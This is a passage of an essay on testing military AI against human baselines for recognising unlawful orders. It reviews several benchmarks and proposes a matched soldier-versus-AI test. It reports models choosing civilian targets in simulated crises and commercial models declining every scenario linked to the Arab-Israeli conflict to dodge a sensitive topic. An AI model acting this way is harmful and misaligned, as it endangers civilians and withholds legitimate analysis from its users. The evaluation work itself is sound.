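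### Military benchmarks without a human baseline

Recent tests of military AI compare models with one another but hardly ever with soldiers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 percent, and the worst 81.1 percent. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and only one of the three answers mentions weighing their deaths against the military advantage. Someone who has learned the rule can pick that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are too many. The test measures knowledge of the rule, and without soldiers' scores for comparison, it is impossible to say whether 95 percent is a good result.

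Li and colleagues came closer to measuring recognition. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, had each model recommend a course of action, and scored whether it mentioned the legal constraints and whether it respected them. These are four of the nine:

| Model | Constraints mentioned | Lawful recommendations | Scenarios declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
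| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Models that mentioned more constraints also broke fewer, and Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to recognize that it applies. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show this, because a more capable model would probably do better at both. Knowing how often models broke constraints they had mentioned would be more informative. The first three models in the table also graded all the answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate weaker models that share its mistakes, although the graders used checklists written by experts in military law, which should have limited such bias.

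The models in these tests refused to answer questions, not to obey unlawful orders. Johns and colleagues count a refusal whenever a model declines to choose an answer, and treat it as a failure. In Li and colleagues' test, no model declined a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, but the three commercial models declined every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, avoiding a sensitive subject rather than judging anything to be illegal.

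Drinkall had three models play the leaders of fictional nations in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, however, and people playing the same game might have chosen civilian targets too. Drinkall acknowledges that he has no baseline for acceptable behavior and suggests comparing models with humans. An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), put experts and models through the same wargame and found that they agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. Because it compared only their choices, it doesn't show whether experts or models were better at recognizing unlawful ones.

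### What decides between the standards

The standard should depend mostly on the machine's job. For a robot sentry, the average soldier is a sensible minimum, while a system that reviews target files should do as well as the lawyers who review them now. Before adopting either, a force should also find out how the machine affects the whole chain of decisions, because even a good machine can make the people around it careless.

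Comparing an AI with a soldier is fair only if both have the same facts. An AI with satellite images and a typed description of the target has an easier task than a private looking into a dark shed, so it may do better because of the images.

Clear cases call for a different standard from contested ones. Nearly everybody should recognize that an order to shoot prisoners is unlawful, so a machine that misses this has failed, even if many tired soldiers would have missed it too. For a contested strike, it makes more sense to check whether the machine's answer falls within the range that competent advisers would give and includes the precautions that a good adviser would have requested.

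Another easy mistake is to compare a machine's recognition rate with soldiers' refusal rate. In the earlier example of 100 soldiers, 80 recognized the criminal order and 40 refused it. A machine that recognizes 70 percent of such orders looks better than the soldiers when compared with their 40 percent refusal rate, but it is worse at recognition, where they reached 80 percent. A machine that calls an order unlawful may also still carry it out when an officer insists.

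### A matched test

Researchers could settle much of this by giving soldiers, officers, legal advisers and the AI system the same orders to judge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes a representative sample of adults as the human baseline. That sample would be a useful fifth group, since the legal test refers to a person of ordinary sense, who need not be a soldier. *BetterBench* (2024) recommends that test designers state whether their human score comes from average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, also calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

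A panel of lawyers from several countries would sort the orders beforehand into clearly unlawful, clearly lawful and contested. The lawful ones should include unpleasant orders, such as a proportionate attack that will probably kill a few civilians. The researchers should write new scenarios, since a model's training data probably includes accounts of My Lai. Some files should leave out an important fact, as in the test suggested for legal advisers.

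Everyone would get the same file and the same time for each order, perhaps two minutes for some and an hour for others. Half the participants would first say whether the order is lawful and then what they would do. The other half would answer these questions in reverse, because the 2025 poll suggests that the sequence matters. A question about reporting would come last. Written answers about refusing only show what participants intend to do, so a smaller study should put soldiers and the AI in a realistic exercise where an officer repeats the order after they object.

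The test needs a lot of orders. A machine that catches all of 20 clearly unlawful orders could still have a true miss rate of about 14 percent. For researchers to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the machine would have to catch all of about 300. No soldier can judge that many carefully, but each could judge 30 from the pool. The machine could judge all of them several times, in different wordings. The researchers could then see how often copies of the machine fail on the same orders, and whether soldiers from the same unit also do.

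A second stage would test the whole chain. The researchers would randomly assign command staffs to work with a legal adviser alone, with an adviser and the machine, or with the machine alone, and count how many unlawful orders each staff approved and how many lawful ones it blocked. In some trials, they would set the machine to give wrong advice. If staffs with both an adviser and the machine approved more unlawful orders than staffs with only an adviser, the force would have a good reason not to use the machine for this job, however well it had scored by itself.
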